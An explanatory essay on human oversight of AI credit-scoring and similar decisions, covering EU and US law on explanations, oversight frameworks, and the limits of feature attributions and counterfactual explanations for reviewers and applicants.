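# Explainability, comprehension and the documentation burden in the oversight of AI decisions

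## Who checks AI decisions and what the law expects them to understand

Human oversight of AI means that people monitor what an AI system does and step in when it goes wrong. It matters most when the system's output determines something important for a person, such as a loan, a job or a medical diagnosis. Many of these systems learn their rules from data, and even their engineers often cannot explain a particular decision. Legislators in Europe and the United States have responded by requiring organisations to explain such decisions and to keep records of how the systems work. These requirements rest on the assumption that people who know why a system produced an output will notice more easily when it is wrong.

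### One refused loan and five people who may check it

Suppose a woman asks her bank to lend her €8,000 to buy a car. The bank's credit-scoring model, trained on the repayment histories of earlier borrowers, puts her risk of default at 9 per cent. The bank's limit is 7 per cent, so it turns her down.

The loan officer may overturn the refusal, but has only the score, the applicant's file and a few minutes to review it. The officer has to spot what is wrong in this one case, such as the model counting a year of parental leave as unemployment. The bank's compliance staff look at thousands of refusals together, because a single file can't show whether the model turns down too many women with good incomes. An outside auditor has to test the system with whatever access the bank and the developer grant. The regulator must establish whether the bank has broken the law and, if so, what it has to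 change. The applicant needs to find out whether the bank used wrong facts about her and whether a complaint has any chance of success.

An overseer is a person whom an organisation assigns to monitor an AI system and intervene when its output or behaviour is wrong. The loan officer and the compliance staff are overseers. The auditor and the regulator provide independent oversight, which is examination of a system or its developer by a body that neither built nor operates the system. The applicant has no oversight role, though she has the strongest reason of the five to look for a mistake.

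Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, divide oversight into three layers. Real-time oversight deals with single outputs before they do harm, as when a radiologist corrects an AI-written report on one patient. Systemic oversight watches the system over many cases and leads to retraining or redesign. Compliance oversight enforces legal and contractual duties. The loan officer works in the real-time layer. The bank's compliance staff work in the compliance layer when they enforce a legal duty, and in the systemic layer when they track refusal rates and ask the developers for a new model. Gaube and colleagues allow oversight to span several organisations, so it can include the auditor, and they treat the law as a wider layer around the other three. Their template puts the people a system affects in the "task layer", the activity under supervision, so the applicant belongs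 there rather than among the overseers.

The layers describe roles, and one person can fill several. A loan officer who uses the score to decide is both a user of the system and its overseer.

In every layer, the overseer's work is to monitor and intervene. Gaube and colleagues treat monitoring as detecting a signal against a noisy background. The relevant cues must be available to the overseer, who must notice them and interpret them correctly. In the loan case, the employment record must be on the screen, and the officer must look at it and realise that the gap is parental leave. To intervene, the officer then needs authority, skill and an action that is feasible in the time available. The framework came out of a 2025 research seminar, where participants tried it on hiring, air traffic control, insulin delivery and medical diagnostics. In the hiring case, applying it revealed that two designated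 overseers might each leave the job to the other. This suggests that the categories are usable, but the exercise did not measure whether overseers who work this way catch more errors.

### Explanation, comprehension and faithfulness

To interpret the evidence on oversight, we need to distinguish four things that people conflate in everyday speech. An explanation is information offered about how or why an AI system produced an output. A system is explainable if such explanations can be produced for it. Comprehension is what a particular person can correctly predict, judge or do about the system after receiving the explanation. Faithfulness is how accurately the explanation reflects what produced the output.

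The bank could send the applicant its complete scoring formula, with several hundred weights. That explanation would be completely faithful, but she would probably comprehend nothing from it and could not say whether paying off her credit card would have helped. Or the bank could write that she had spent too little time in her current job, when her address had actually decided the outcome. She would easily follow this explanation and feel that she understood, but it would be unfaithful. Her predictions about the model would still be wrong, so she would also lack comprehension as defined above.

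Comprehension can also arise without an explanation. A loan officer who has watched the model for five years may know that it nearly always refuses people in their first year of self-employment, and may predict its output well. Even an unfaithful explanation can help with prediction. Suppose the officer uses the rule of thumb that the model refuses anyone with less than twelve months in a job, while the model really counts salary payments into the account. The rule misdescribes the mechanism but gives the right forecast for most applicants, though it fails for one who recently changed banks. Faithfulness, unlike comprehension, requires an explanation because it is a property of explanations.

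Many scoring models are too complex for anyone to read directly, so their developers rely on post-hoc explanations, which a separate procedure computes after the model has produced its output. Two forms recur in the law and in the experiments. A feature attribution states how much each input contributed to the output ("short employment contributed most"). A counterfactual explanation describes a change in the inputs that would have led to a different output ("with €150 less in monthly debt payments, the bank would have approved the loan").

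### Four conditions for effective oversight

A loan officer may understand that a refusal is wrong and still let it stand. In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) take the purpose of oversight to be reducing risk and ask what a person needs in order to avert a risk. They hold that an overseer is effective if and only if four conditions are met.

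The overseer must have causal power, meaning the ability to change the system or its effects. A stop button that does not work gives only a "pseudo-option", and so does an objection that everyone ignores by default. The power needed depends on the setting. A factory robot may need a stop button, while for a tool that ranks university applicants, it may be enough that the overseer can disregard the ranking and report problems to the supplier. Epistemic access means sufficient, though not perfect, knowledge of the situation, including the state of the system, the risks, the available interventions and their likely results. Self-control means that the overseer can choose any of the available actions and carry it through, which fails if the work is so dull that a normal person's mind wanders. An overseer could fully meet these three conditions and still lack the last, fitting intentions, which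 means wanting to reduce the risk. Sterz and colleagues give the example of a racist who supervises an admissions system and overrides it whenever it ranks people of colour highly.

Sterz and colleagues hold that moral responsibility consists of causal power, epistemic access and self-control, and that effective oversight requires moral responsibility plus fitting intentions. On this account, a loan officer who had no way of knowing that the score was wrong is not morally responsible for letting it through, regardless of the bank's procedures. They caution against applying this to law, where definitions of responsibility differ.

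Explainability therefore has a limited role in oversight. Sterz and colleagues list sixteen factors that help or hinder an overseer, including training, fatigue, time pressure and job design. The understandability of the system is one of them, and it affects only epistemic access, so an explanation cannot give the loan officer the authority to approve the loan or a reason to want to approve it.

Some of the other factors directly hinder understanding. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output and neglect evidence against it. It becomes more likely when the system is usually right, because checking then seldom finds an error. It leads to over-reliance, which means accepting wrong outputs. Overseers should instead achieve appropriate reliance, accepting right outputs and rejecting wrong ones. A duty to justify their decisions may make overseers more careful, but Sterz and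 colleagues point out that someone who must file a report after every override may stop overriding. Conflicts of role also undermine appropriate reliance, as they would for a loan officer with a sales target.

The conditions can fail for expert bodies as well as for clerks. In 2020 the exams regulator Ofqual used an algorithm to standardise school grades in England, and about 40 per cent of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Ofqual had an external advisory group, but the group had no power to change how the algorithm was applied, according to *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a paper by the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees data protection in the EU's own institutions. The group therefore lacked causal power, however well its members understood the algorithm.

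Sterz and colleagues deliberately leave "sufficient" knowledge and "fitting" intentions vague because different settings need different amounts of each, and they don't specify how much is enough. A bank could therefore use the four conditions to find out what its loan officers lack, but could hardly use them to certify that the officers have enough. Later work also uses the conditions to diagnose what is missing. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), for example, connects them to features of a well-designed job, such as autonomy and a stimulating task.

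### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, imposes its heaviest duties for "high-risk" systems. Annex III lists the uses that count as high-risk, including assessing individuals' creditworthiness. The Act distinguishes the provider, who develops a system or puts it on the market, from the deployer, who uses it. In the loan case, the provider might be a software company and the deployer is the bank.

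| Article | Duty | Date for credit scoring |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | The provider writes technical documentation before the system goes on the market and keeps it up to date, so that authorities can assess compliance. | 2 December 2027 |
| 13 | The provider makes the system transparent enough for the deployer to interpret its output and use it appropriately, and supplies instructions for use. | 2 December 2027 |
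| 14 | The provider designs the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. | 2 December 2027 |
| 86 | The deployer gives an affected person, on request, clear and meaningful explanations of the system's role in the decision and of the decision's main elements. | 2 August 2026 under the general rule, with a doubt that the text below explains |

Technical documentation is the record of a system's purpose, data, design, tests, risks and limits. It is used in the conformity assessment, the procedure for showing that a product meets the legal requirements. For credit scoring, the Act lets the provider do this assessment without an outside body.

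Article 14 comes closest to specifying what an overseer should understand. Sterz and colleagues read its first paragraph as setting a minimum level of effectiveness for oversight measures, and its second as making the purpose of oversight the prevention or reduction of risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. The fourth paragraph, more concretely, requires that the system be provided to the deployer in a form that lets overseers understand its capacities and limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. Of the four conditions, this list covers epistemic access and causal power well, touches on self-control by mentioning automation bias, and omits intentions. Every item also concerns what the overseer is in a position to do, so a provider can satisfy the text by supplying an interface, instructions and an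 interpretation tool. Nothing in the paragraph requires anyone to test whether the loan officer can tell a wrong score from a right one after using them.

These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them days earlier through an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI. It was published in the Official Journal on 24 July as Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 and entered into force on 27 July. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* describes the extension as covering most of the high-risk obligations in Chapter III, which contains Articles 11, 13 and 14. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the new date is 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in fields such as employment, education and access to essential services, and 2 August 2028 for AI inside products already covered by EU safety law. Until December 2027,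 the AI Act therefore does not require the maker of a credit-scoring model to document it or design it for oversight.

It is less clear when Article 86 starts to apply. It belongs to Chapter IX, on enforcement and remedies, and SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* stresses that the Omnibus keeps the general date of 2 August 2026 and postpones only individual obligations and certain categories of system. On that reading, the applicant can already ask for her explanation. But the right covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that classify a system as high-risk are in Chapter III, so a bank could argue that it doesn't have to grant a request before December 2027. Article 86 also applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide the right to an explanation, and for loans other EU law mostly provides it.

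### Data protection law and the meaning of "solely"

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied since 2018, and the Omnibus dates do not affect it. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. It allows exceptions where the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the organisation must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express a view and contest the decision. Article 15 adds a right of access, which for automated decisions includes "meaningful information about the logic involved".

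Scholars argued for years over whether this amounts to a right to an explanation. *Habemus a Right to an Explanation* (Nannini, 2024) reviews the dispute. Selbst and Powles, and Goodman and Flaxman, derived such a right from the requirement of meaningful information together with the safeguards in Article 22. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi replied that the word "explanation" appears only in a non-binding recital, and that the articles guarantee only general information about how a system works. The difference is large in practice, because an applicant given general information learns that the bank considers income and employment, but she needs an explanation of the decision to learn why the bank rejected her.

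The word "solely" raised a second problem, because a bank whose loan officer signs every refusal can say that no decision is fully automated. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) limited this argument in December 2023 in the SCHUFA case, which concerned a German credit agency. Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* summarises the ruling: producing a credit score is itself an automated decision where a third party "draws strongly" on the score in deciding about a contract. The agency that computes the score then falls under Article 22, even though the third party sends the refusal. The EDPS similarly considers a process in effect automated where an operator accepts an output mainly because a machine produced it. It advises organisations whose staff rely heavily on a system's recommendations to treat the system as if it operated alone. Neither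 rule makes clear whether a decision is automated when a loan officer examines each file carefully and usually agrees with the model.

### The Dun & Bradstreet ruling

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), case C-203/22, the CJEU considered what "meaningful information" is. A mobile phone operator had refused a €10-a-month contract to a woman identified as CK because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria had rated her insufficiently creditworthy.

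CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered the agency to disclose the logic involved. The agency challenged the order in court, citing a trade secret, but the Federal Administrative Court ruled against it in October 2019. The agency had told CK little more than that certain socio-demographic data about her had received "equal weighting", and the court held that nobody could understand from this how her score had come about. That decision became final, but the agency supplied nothing further. The City of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcement, decided that the agency had already done enough, and CK sued again.

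The Administrative Court of Vienna now had to decide exactly what the agency must hand over, and it appointed an expert. The expert asked for the personal data behind each factor in the score, the mathematical formula, the value CK had received on each factor, and the intervals within which different data earn the same value. To let CK check this information, the agency was also to supply a list of scores computed under the same rule in the six months before and after hers. The court had reason to want a check, because the information CK had received showed that she had very good credit standing, while the assessment sent to the operator had led it to refuse her over €10 a month.

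In its judgment of 27 February 2025, the CJEU held that Article 15 confers a genuine right to an explanation. The person may require the organisation to explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" to their data to reach the result, in a concise, transparent, intelligible and easily accessible form. The court reasoned that the information is meant to help people use their Article 22 rights to state their view and contest the decision, and that they cannot contest reasons they do not understand.

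Disclosing the algorithm therefore does not meet the requirement. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is concise and intelligible enough for the person to act on. The duty to explain applies even when the processing is complex. The judges said a national court could accept, for example, telling the person to what extent a change in her data would have led to a different result, which is a counterfactual explanation. The court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), adds that the person must be able to understand which of her data were used and how.

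The phrase "actually applied" requires faithfulness, and the word "intelligible" is aimed at comprehension. The formula that the Viennese expert wanted would have been faithful but not intelligible. The expert wanted it for verification, which the ruling allows CK only in part. She may check whether the agency holds correct data about her, and the agency must explain the gap between the good score it showed her and the bad one it sold. But the judges did not give her the means to test whether a short, readable explanation is true, so she could not tell if a clear counterfactual from the agency was wrong.

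On trade secrets, the court ruled that an organisation that wants to withhold protected information must submit it to the supervisory authority or a court, which weighs the interests and decides how much the person sees. Austria's rule that a trade secret generally overrides the right of access was therefore incompatible with the GDPR. The result resembles a scheme that Nannini attributes to Kaminski, under which individuals receive intelligible information while regulators and experts get deeper access. This arrangement works only if someone at the authority has the time and skill to examine the secret material. CK's case suggests that the process can be slow, since more than five years passed between the final Austrian decision in her favour and the ruling on what that decision obliged the agency to tell her.

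### The consumer credit directive

A more specific rule applies to loans from 20 November 2026, when member states must start applying Directive (EU) 2023/2225 on consumer credit. Under Article 18, a consumer whose creditworthiness assessment involves automated processing of personal data can demand human intervention from the lender. This includes a clear and comprehensible explanation of the assessment, covering the logic and risks of the automated processing and its effect on the decision. The consumer may also state a view and ask the lender to review both the assessment and the decision.

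The condition is that the assessment "involves" automated processing, whereas the GDPR covers decisions based "solely" on it. The woman who was refused the car loan is therefore covered even if a loan officer looked at her file carefully. The review also returns the case to a member of the bank's staff, who has to understand the score well enough to disagree with it.

Explaining an AI decision may be difficult because, as Piernot observes in *Who is responsible when the AI is wrong?*, the organisation that must explain it often does not hold the evidence. A bank may buy its credit scores from an agency that runs another company's model. Companies that connect such services to their own software often log the inputs and outputs, but not the model version, the thresholds or the later processing that shaped a particular result. If the supplier has since updated the model, it can be impossible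 to establish which configuration led to the applicant's rejection.

### The United States

American law has required reasons for credit refusals since the 1970s, long before lenders used machine learning. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rule, Regulation B, a lender that refuses an applicant must state the specific principal reasons or tell her that she can ask for them. Saying that she failed to reach a qualifying score is not enough. Under the official commentary on Regulation B, the reasons must be the ones the lender actually used, even if the applicant would not see how they relate to creditworthiness. But the lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against her, so "length of residence" is an acceptable reason. Compared with the European ruling, the American rules are strict about faithfulness but do little to ensure comprehension, since the applicant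 learns which factors mattered but not what would have changed the outcome.

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal regulator, applied these rules to AI in two circulars. In 2022 it stated that lenders may not use a complex algorithm if they cannot give specific and accurate reasons. In 2023 it warned lenders against ticking the nearest item on the Bureau's sample form when the true reason was something else. The Bureau withdrew both circulars in May 2025, along with dozens of other guidance documents. Lenders must still give specific reasons because the statute and Regulation B remain in force. The withdrawal removed the Bureau's published position that complexity is no defence, the same point on which the CJEU had ruled three months earlier.

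Some states have tried to go further. Colorado went furthest, but has since replaced its law with a narrower one. Its AI Act of 2024 would have required impact assessments of high-risk systems. The act was postponed from February to 30 June 2026 and faced a federal legal challenge and criticism from industry. Governor Jared Polis then signed a replacement, SB 26-189, on 14 May 2026. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) notes that the new law drops the impact assessments. The remaining duty is mainly to inform people about consequential decisions and adverse outcomes. Skadden's *Colorado Repeals and Replaces Its AI Act* (2026) explains that an adverse outcome is a decision that materially reduces a consumer's access to an opportunity or service, or leaves her with materially worse terms. A loan at a higher rate can therefore count, as can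 a refusal.

The new law takes effect on 1 January 2027 if the attorney general completes the necessary rules by then. People who receive an adverse decision will be able to correct inaccurate personal data and, in some cases, obtain human review. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a Washington advocacy group, objects in *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* that the law exempts many of the industries most likely to use such systems. Only the attorney general can enforce the law, so an applicant cannot sue under it if a lender ignores her request for correction or review.

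## Why an accurate explanation may not help a reviewer

European law requires a bank to explain the procedure it actually applied, and American law requires it to give the reasons it actually used. Even if a bank complies and gives its loan officer an accurate explanation of every refusal, the officer still has to decide whether a particular refusal is wrong. The explanation describes how the model got from the applicant's file to the score, but it doesn't establish whether the file is correct or whether the applicant would repay.

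### Dividing a score between income and debt

Many feature attributions rest on the Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 for dividing a group's joint gains among its members. For a scoring model, the inputs take the place of the members. Each input receives its average effect on the score over all the orders in which one could add the inputs:

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

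Here n is the number of inputs, and v(S) is the score when the model has only the inputs in the set S. The sum runs over every set S that leaves out input i. The right-hand bracket is the change in the score when i is added to S. The left-hand bracket is the share of all orderings of the inputs in which exactly those in S come before i. Since most models need a value for every input, the software replaces each missing input with values from other applicants and averages the resulting scores.

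A simple model might score applicants from 0 to 100 on income and debt, and a bank might lend to anyone who scores at least 30. The woman who wants the car loan has a score of 50 with neither input, which is the average for all applicants. Her score is 40 with her income alone, 35 with her debt alone, and 20 with both.

| Order | Change from income | Change from debt |
|---|---|---|
| Income first, then debt | 50 to 40: −10 | 40 to 20: −20 |
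| Debt first, then income | 35 to 20: −15 | 50 to 35: −15 |
| Average (Shapley value) | −12.5 | −17.5 |

The two values add up to −30, the difference between her score of 20 and the average of 50. Alone, one input would lower her score by 10 points and the other by 15, or 25 in all. The remaining 5 points come off because the model subtracts more for a low income when debt is high, and the Shapley value splits them equally between the two inputs. With 20 inputs there are more than a million sets to evaluate, so in practice software estimates the values.

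The attribution formula uses only the model and the recorded inputs, not whether the applicant would repay. A second applicant with the same income and debt therefore also gets −12.5 and −17.5, even if one would pay every instalment and the other would default. The attribution does not help a loan officer tell them apart.

Wrong data cause a similar problem. Suppose she pays €400 a month on her debts, but her file shows €600 because a credit register still lists a loan she has paid off. The model used €600, so the −17.5 is completely faithful, and it would have been the same if the €600 had been correct. The attribution gives the officer a reason to check the debt first, which may save time, but it doesn't indicate that the record is wrong.

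### Finding the nearest approval

To produce a counterfactual explanation, software searches for changed inputs x′ that lead to the opposite decision and are as close as possible to the applicant's real inputs x. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell proposed the method in 2017, and one advantage is that it works without examining the model's internals. In the loan case, the search might lower the applicant's monthly debt payments step by step until, at €450, her score reaches 31. The bank could then tell her that it would have approved the loan if her debt payments had been €450 instead of €600.

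The software might also have approved the loan if she had earned €2,700 a month instead of €2,400. Which change is smaller depends on how the software weighs a euro of income against a euro of debt. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (Huang and Grote, 2026) calls it contentious to assume that a sensible measure of similarity exists.

The choice of explanation matters when the record is wrong. She will notice the error if the bank tells her about the debt, because she pays only €400 and should already have passed, but not if it tells her about the income, which is equally true of the model. Huang and Grote describe a mortgage applicant in the same position, whose bank has recorded her debt-to-income ratio incorrectly. They recommend that the bank show applicants the data it holds and ask them to confirm it. This is easier than hoping the bank gives the right counterfactual,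 and it doesn't require explaining the model.

### Different explanations of the same refusal

Two faithful attributions can give different main reasons for the same refusal. The calculation above compared the woman with all applicants. Suppose the bank instead compares her with approved applicants, whose average score is 70. The score is now 45 with her income alone, 55 with her debt alone, and still 20 with both. The attribution becomes −30 for income and −20 for debt. The model and her file are the same, but income has replaced debt as the largest factor. A lender that must name its principal reason could defend naming either income or debt.

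Other methods add an approximation. The widely used LIME generates artificial applicants who resemble the real one, obtains the model's scores for them and fits a simple linear formula to the results. Leonelli (2026), in *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation*, objects that a tiny change in the inputs can produce a very different explanation while the prediction stays the same. Leonelli attributes this instability to replacing a complex function with a simpler one, and doubts that better software can fix it. An officer who sees different reasons for two nearly identical refusals may wrongly conclude that the model treated the applicants differently. The objection applies less to exact Shapley values, which use no substitute formula but do change with the comparison group.

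A faithful explanation may also be too long for a reviewer to read. A faithful attribution for a model with 20 inputs has 20 numbers, and an officer with a few minutes per file might read three. If the three largest account for 15 of the 30 points that an applicant lost, an explanation limited to those three omits half of the loss and may omit an input that someone recorded wrongly.

*Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements* (2026) uses the law to try to settle such conflicts. A legal expert on the team grouped the AI Act's demands, and the team translated them into requirements for faithfulness, robustness and complexity, marking each as mandatory, desirable or unspecified. The team then ranked explanation methods by how well they fit. The ranking can help a provider choose a method, but it can't predict whether a loan officer will catch an error,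 because it rates explanations without testing their readers. Even faithfulness has several competing measures, and *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) is about the conflicts among them.

### Errors nearby and errors in the case itself

Common sense might make up for what an explanation lacks. If an attribution shows that a higher income lowered an applicant's score, the officer can suspect a fault without knowing whether the applicant would repay. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (Freiesleben, Meding and König, 2026) examines how much such a suspicion proves.

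Freiesleben and colleagues separate contestation from recourse. A loan applicant who seeks recourse accepts the refusal and wants to know what to change before she applies again, while one who contests it believes that it is wrong and needs evidence to overturn it. They judge the refusal by the bank's own standards. If the bank lends to people whose probability of repayment exceeds a certain threshold, a refusal is wrong when the applicant's true data put her above it.

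The paper's main example uses German Credit, a public dataset of 1,000 loan applicants, to train a decision tree, a model that sorts applicants through a series of yes-or-no questions. For everyone the tree refused, the paper computes counterfactuals, which are changes to the application that would have led to approval. One applicant had asked for 1,344 and would have received the loan by asking for 1,382. LIME, a method that estimates how much each input contributed to a decision, also gave the requested amount a positive weight. Borrowing more should not make someone a safer customer, so the tree must be wrong somewhere, but the mistake may be the approval at 1,382 rather than the refusal at 1,344.

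The researchers let this tree grow without limit to make it complex, and it classified only 68 per cent of the test cases correctly. Approving everyone would have been right in about 70 per cent of them. The example therefore shows that the situation can arise, but gives little evidence of how often it does in banks.

A simple example supports the general claim. Let an applicant's true probability of repayment equal a single input x between 0 and 1, and let the bank lend when that probability is above 0.5. The bank's faulty model estimates the probability as 2x when x is below 0.5, and as 2 − 2x otherwise. For an applicant at 0.2, the model gives 0.4, and the bank correctly refuses her. The nearest counterfactual lies just above 0.25, where the model switches to approval. This exposes a real error, because the model approves people just above 0.25 who are unlikely to repay, but that error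 is no reason to lend to the applicant at 0.2.

A more faithful explanation would not help. At x = 0.6, the model's estimate falls as x rises, although people with a higher x are more likely to repay. LIME reproduces this falling line perfectly, so it correctly shows that the model conflicts with common sense. Yet the approval is correct, because the model's estimate of 0.8 and the true probability of 0.6 are both above the threshold. Every other decision within 0.1 of this x is also correct.

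Freiesleben and colleagues conclude that a conflict between an explanation and a sound intuition proves only that the model errs somewhere near the applicant. Most models make such errors, so the conflict is a weak reason to reverse a decision. The intuition may also be unsound. For example, two applicants aged 17 and 18 may look almost identical, but only the 18-year-old may sign a loan contract. Very high incomes also sometimes go with volatile self-employment.

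### Evidence that can overturn a refusal

Freiesleben and colleagues identify three kinds of evidence that can count against the decision itself: disagreement among equally good models, wrong data, and relevant facts that the model has no input for.

Models disagree because developers make choices that the data do not settle, such as which random numbers to start training with. Different choices can produce models that are equally accurate overall but disagree about individuals, which researchers call predictive multiplicity. Suppose the bank trains 100 such models on the same data, and 30 of them approve the applicant's car loan. If her recorded data are accurate, either approval or refusal is correct, so at least 30 of the models are wrong about her, and a model picked at random has at least a 30 per cent chance of being wrong.

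Freiesleben and colleagues argue that when some models would approve a loan applicant and others would refuse her, the bank cannot defend a refusal unless it has a good reason to prefer the model it used. One of the two groups of models must be wrong, but it could be the smaller one, so the disagreement never guarantees that more than half the models are wrong. It shows that the refusal was partly a matter of chance, but not that she should get the loan.

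She has a stronger case if the bank's data about her are wrong. If she proves that she pays €400 a month and the model approves her with the corrected figure, the bank could uphold the refusal only by questioning its own model. To find this out, she needs to see her recorded data and try a limited number of alternative inputs, which Freiesleben and colleagues call what-if access.

The bank's model may also leave out something important, such as the applicant's signed contract for a better-paid job. Freiesleben and colleagues prove that using additional information never increases the expected number of wrong decisions, provided that the predictions make the best possible use of it. But banks rarely have data on how such a contract affects repayment, so the review becomes a negotiation in which the applicant has to persuade the loan officer.

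They suggest that the GDPR arguably already gives people access to all this, since it lets them state their view and, under its recitals, organisations should correct inaccurate data and minimise errors. This would require more than the Dun & Bradstreet ruling, which treated a counterfactual as a possible form of explanation. They concede that training several models, opening the system to queries and answering every submission would be costly for banks and could reveal trade secrets.

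Past legal disputes are consistent with the emphasis on evidence. *Beyond Explanation* (Stewart, 2026) analysed 168 cases about algorithmic decisions from 2012 to 2025. Among those with a final outcome, people who obtained evidence about the system succeeded in 101 of 109 cases, compared with 1 of 11 for people who obtained none. In one successful case, the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission reached a $365,000 settlement with the tutoring company iTutorGroup because the pattern of rejections showed that its software was filtering out older applicants. An explanation of a single rejection would not have revealed that pattern.

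The gap between the two groups probably overstates the value of access. Stewart, who coded all the cases alone, warns that selection effects almost certainly contribute to it. Claimants were also counted as having partial access if they could make specific, testable claims about the system, so the measure of access partly reflects how well developed their cases were. In six cases against online platforms, the claimants had full access but still lost because American law shields platforms from liability.

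### What counterfactuals can still do for an applicant

Huang and Grote count evidence as useful if it shows a serious enough possibility of error to justify a review, whereas Freiesleben and colleagues require it to justify reversing the decision. By Huang and Grote's lower standard, the German applicant whom the tree would have approved for a larger loan probably has a case for review. The two papers therefore disagree more about how much an applicant should have to prove than about what a counterfactual shows.

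Counterfactuals are most useful against discrimination. If a hiring system would have invited a candidate to an interview had he been white, with everything else unchanged, he can cite that fact to demand a review. Freiesleben and colleagues deliberately leave such ethical grounds aside. A counterfactual of this kind exposes discrimination only if the system uses the characteristic itself. A model that relies on postcodes in a segregated city may disadvantage the same people, even though changing the candidate's recorded race would not change the decision.

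A counterfactual is often only the start of an argument. Huang and Grote discuss Kyle Behm, an American with bipolar disorder whom employers rejected for low-skilled service jobs after personality tests. His complaint of discrimination depended on the counterfactual that a better test result would have got him an interview. But he also had to show that his illness had lowered the result and that the illness did not affect his work.

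There are also too many counterfactuals to disclose them all. A system might reject a Black woman who would still have been rejected as a white woman or a Black man, but would have been accepted as a white man. To rule out discrimination, someone has to test every combination of protected characteristics, and ten yes-or-no characteristics can be changed in 1,023 combinations. An organisation that selects which counterfactuals to disclose can leave out the damaging ones. Sullivan and Kasirzadeh call this explanation hacking.

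Huang and Grote would therefore let applicants question the model themselves, with help from a case worker who knows the law and the system. The number of questions has to be limited, because unlimited queries could let someone reconstruct the model or infer other people's data. Freiesleben and colleagues recommend similar what-if access, and Stewart proposes much the same under the name of counterfactual interrogation. Huang and Grote leave open how much such a service may cost, and they warn against treating counterfactuals alone as a cheap solution.

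### When an explanation makes an answer cheaper to check

A loan officer has minutes to make a decision, while an applicant may spend weeks preparing a complaint. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that an explanation improves decisions like the loan officer's only to the extent that it lets the person verify the AI's answer.

They illustrate this with a maze. Without an explanation, a person given an AI's answer that a path leads from the entrance to the exit has to solve the maze or take the answer on trust. If the AI draws the path, the person can follow it to see whether it crosses a wall. Checking takes far less work than solving, so people can accept the right answers quickly and save their effort for the wrong ones. An unbroken path proves that the maze has a solution. The drawing helps less if the path crosses a wall, because the maze may still have another path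 to the exit.

Feature attributions usually don't give the reader a quicker way to check the AI's answer. An AI that judges whether a hotel review is fake can highlight the words that influenced it most, but those words don't show the reader whether the review is fake. Fok and Weld listed 29 results from earlier experiments to support their theory. In the five where the explanation allowed verification, people working with the AI outperformed both people alone and the AI alone. In the other 24, no such gain could clearly be credited to the explanations. Fok and Weld themselves judged which explanations allowed verification, and the results were already public, so the pattern illustrates the theory more than it tests it. Later experiments directly varied how much effort checking took.

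The officer can't check a credit score the way one can check the drawn path, because repayment lies in the future, but some of the score's inputs can be checked. If the officer's screen showed that the €600 came from a two-year-old register entry, one call to the applicant or the other lender might establish whether the figure is still correct. On Fok and Weld's theory, this note would help the officer more than a precise attribution of −17.5, even though it barely explains the model.

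They even call faithfulness "largely irrelevant" to decision performance. The claim covers only single decisions, and they accept that faithful explanations may be useful for debugging or auditing a model. The bank's compliance staff need faithful explanations for these purposes. If the model relies on applicants' addresses but its explanations mention job tenure, the staff could read thousands of them and never find the problem.

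### Models that people can read

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin rejects post-hoc explanation for high-stakes decisions. As Leonelli summarises her 2019 argument, these explanations are unstable and often unfaithful to the model, and they offer no formal guarantee of accountability. She wants organisations to use models that people can read directly instead.

This is realistic for credit scoring. Suppose the bank used a points table that deducts one point for every €20 of monthly debt payments. An officer who discovers that the applicant pays €400 rather than €600 can add back 10 points, raising her score from 20 to 30, and approve the loan. The table lets the officer test what-if changes by hand. It also removes the question of whether an explanation is faithful to the model, because the officer reads the model itself. But it still can't distinguish between two applicants with the same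 points, even if only one of them would repay. The next section covers experiments that have tested whether readable models improve people's judgements.

In *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability*, Buijsman (2026) cites several studies that found no clear trade-off between a model's accuracy and its explainability.

Leonelli replies to Rudin that in many fields the choice no longer exists, because a decision tree cannot replace a large language model. This is plausible for systems that have to read letters or medical notes, but much less so for a score computed from a few dozen numbers. For the harder cases, Leonelli proposes using a language model to read the text and a Bayesian network to draw the inferences. The network is a diagram of variables and the probabilities that connect them. Experts would specify it in advance, and anyone affected could examine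 it. The proposal remains theoretical, and Leonelli calls the translation from text into the network's variables its most uncertain part. If the language model misread a letter about debts, people could inspect the network's calculation, but the result would still be based on a false figure.

### Whether accuracy is enough

Some philosophers see no need for explanations if an AI system is accurate enough. Buijsman sets out three versions of this view. London argues that doctors have long relied on treatments without being able to explain how they work, and that preferring a less accurate but explainable system would leave some patients undiagnosed. Durán and Jongsma hold that a doctor may trust a reliable system, but by reliable they mean more than scoring well on tests. A program that predicts criminality from faces would fail their standard, however well it performed, because experts know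 that facial structure is no guide to crime. Krishnan adds that organisations can detect discrimination by comparing outcomes across groups, without looking inside the model.

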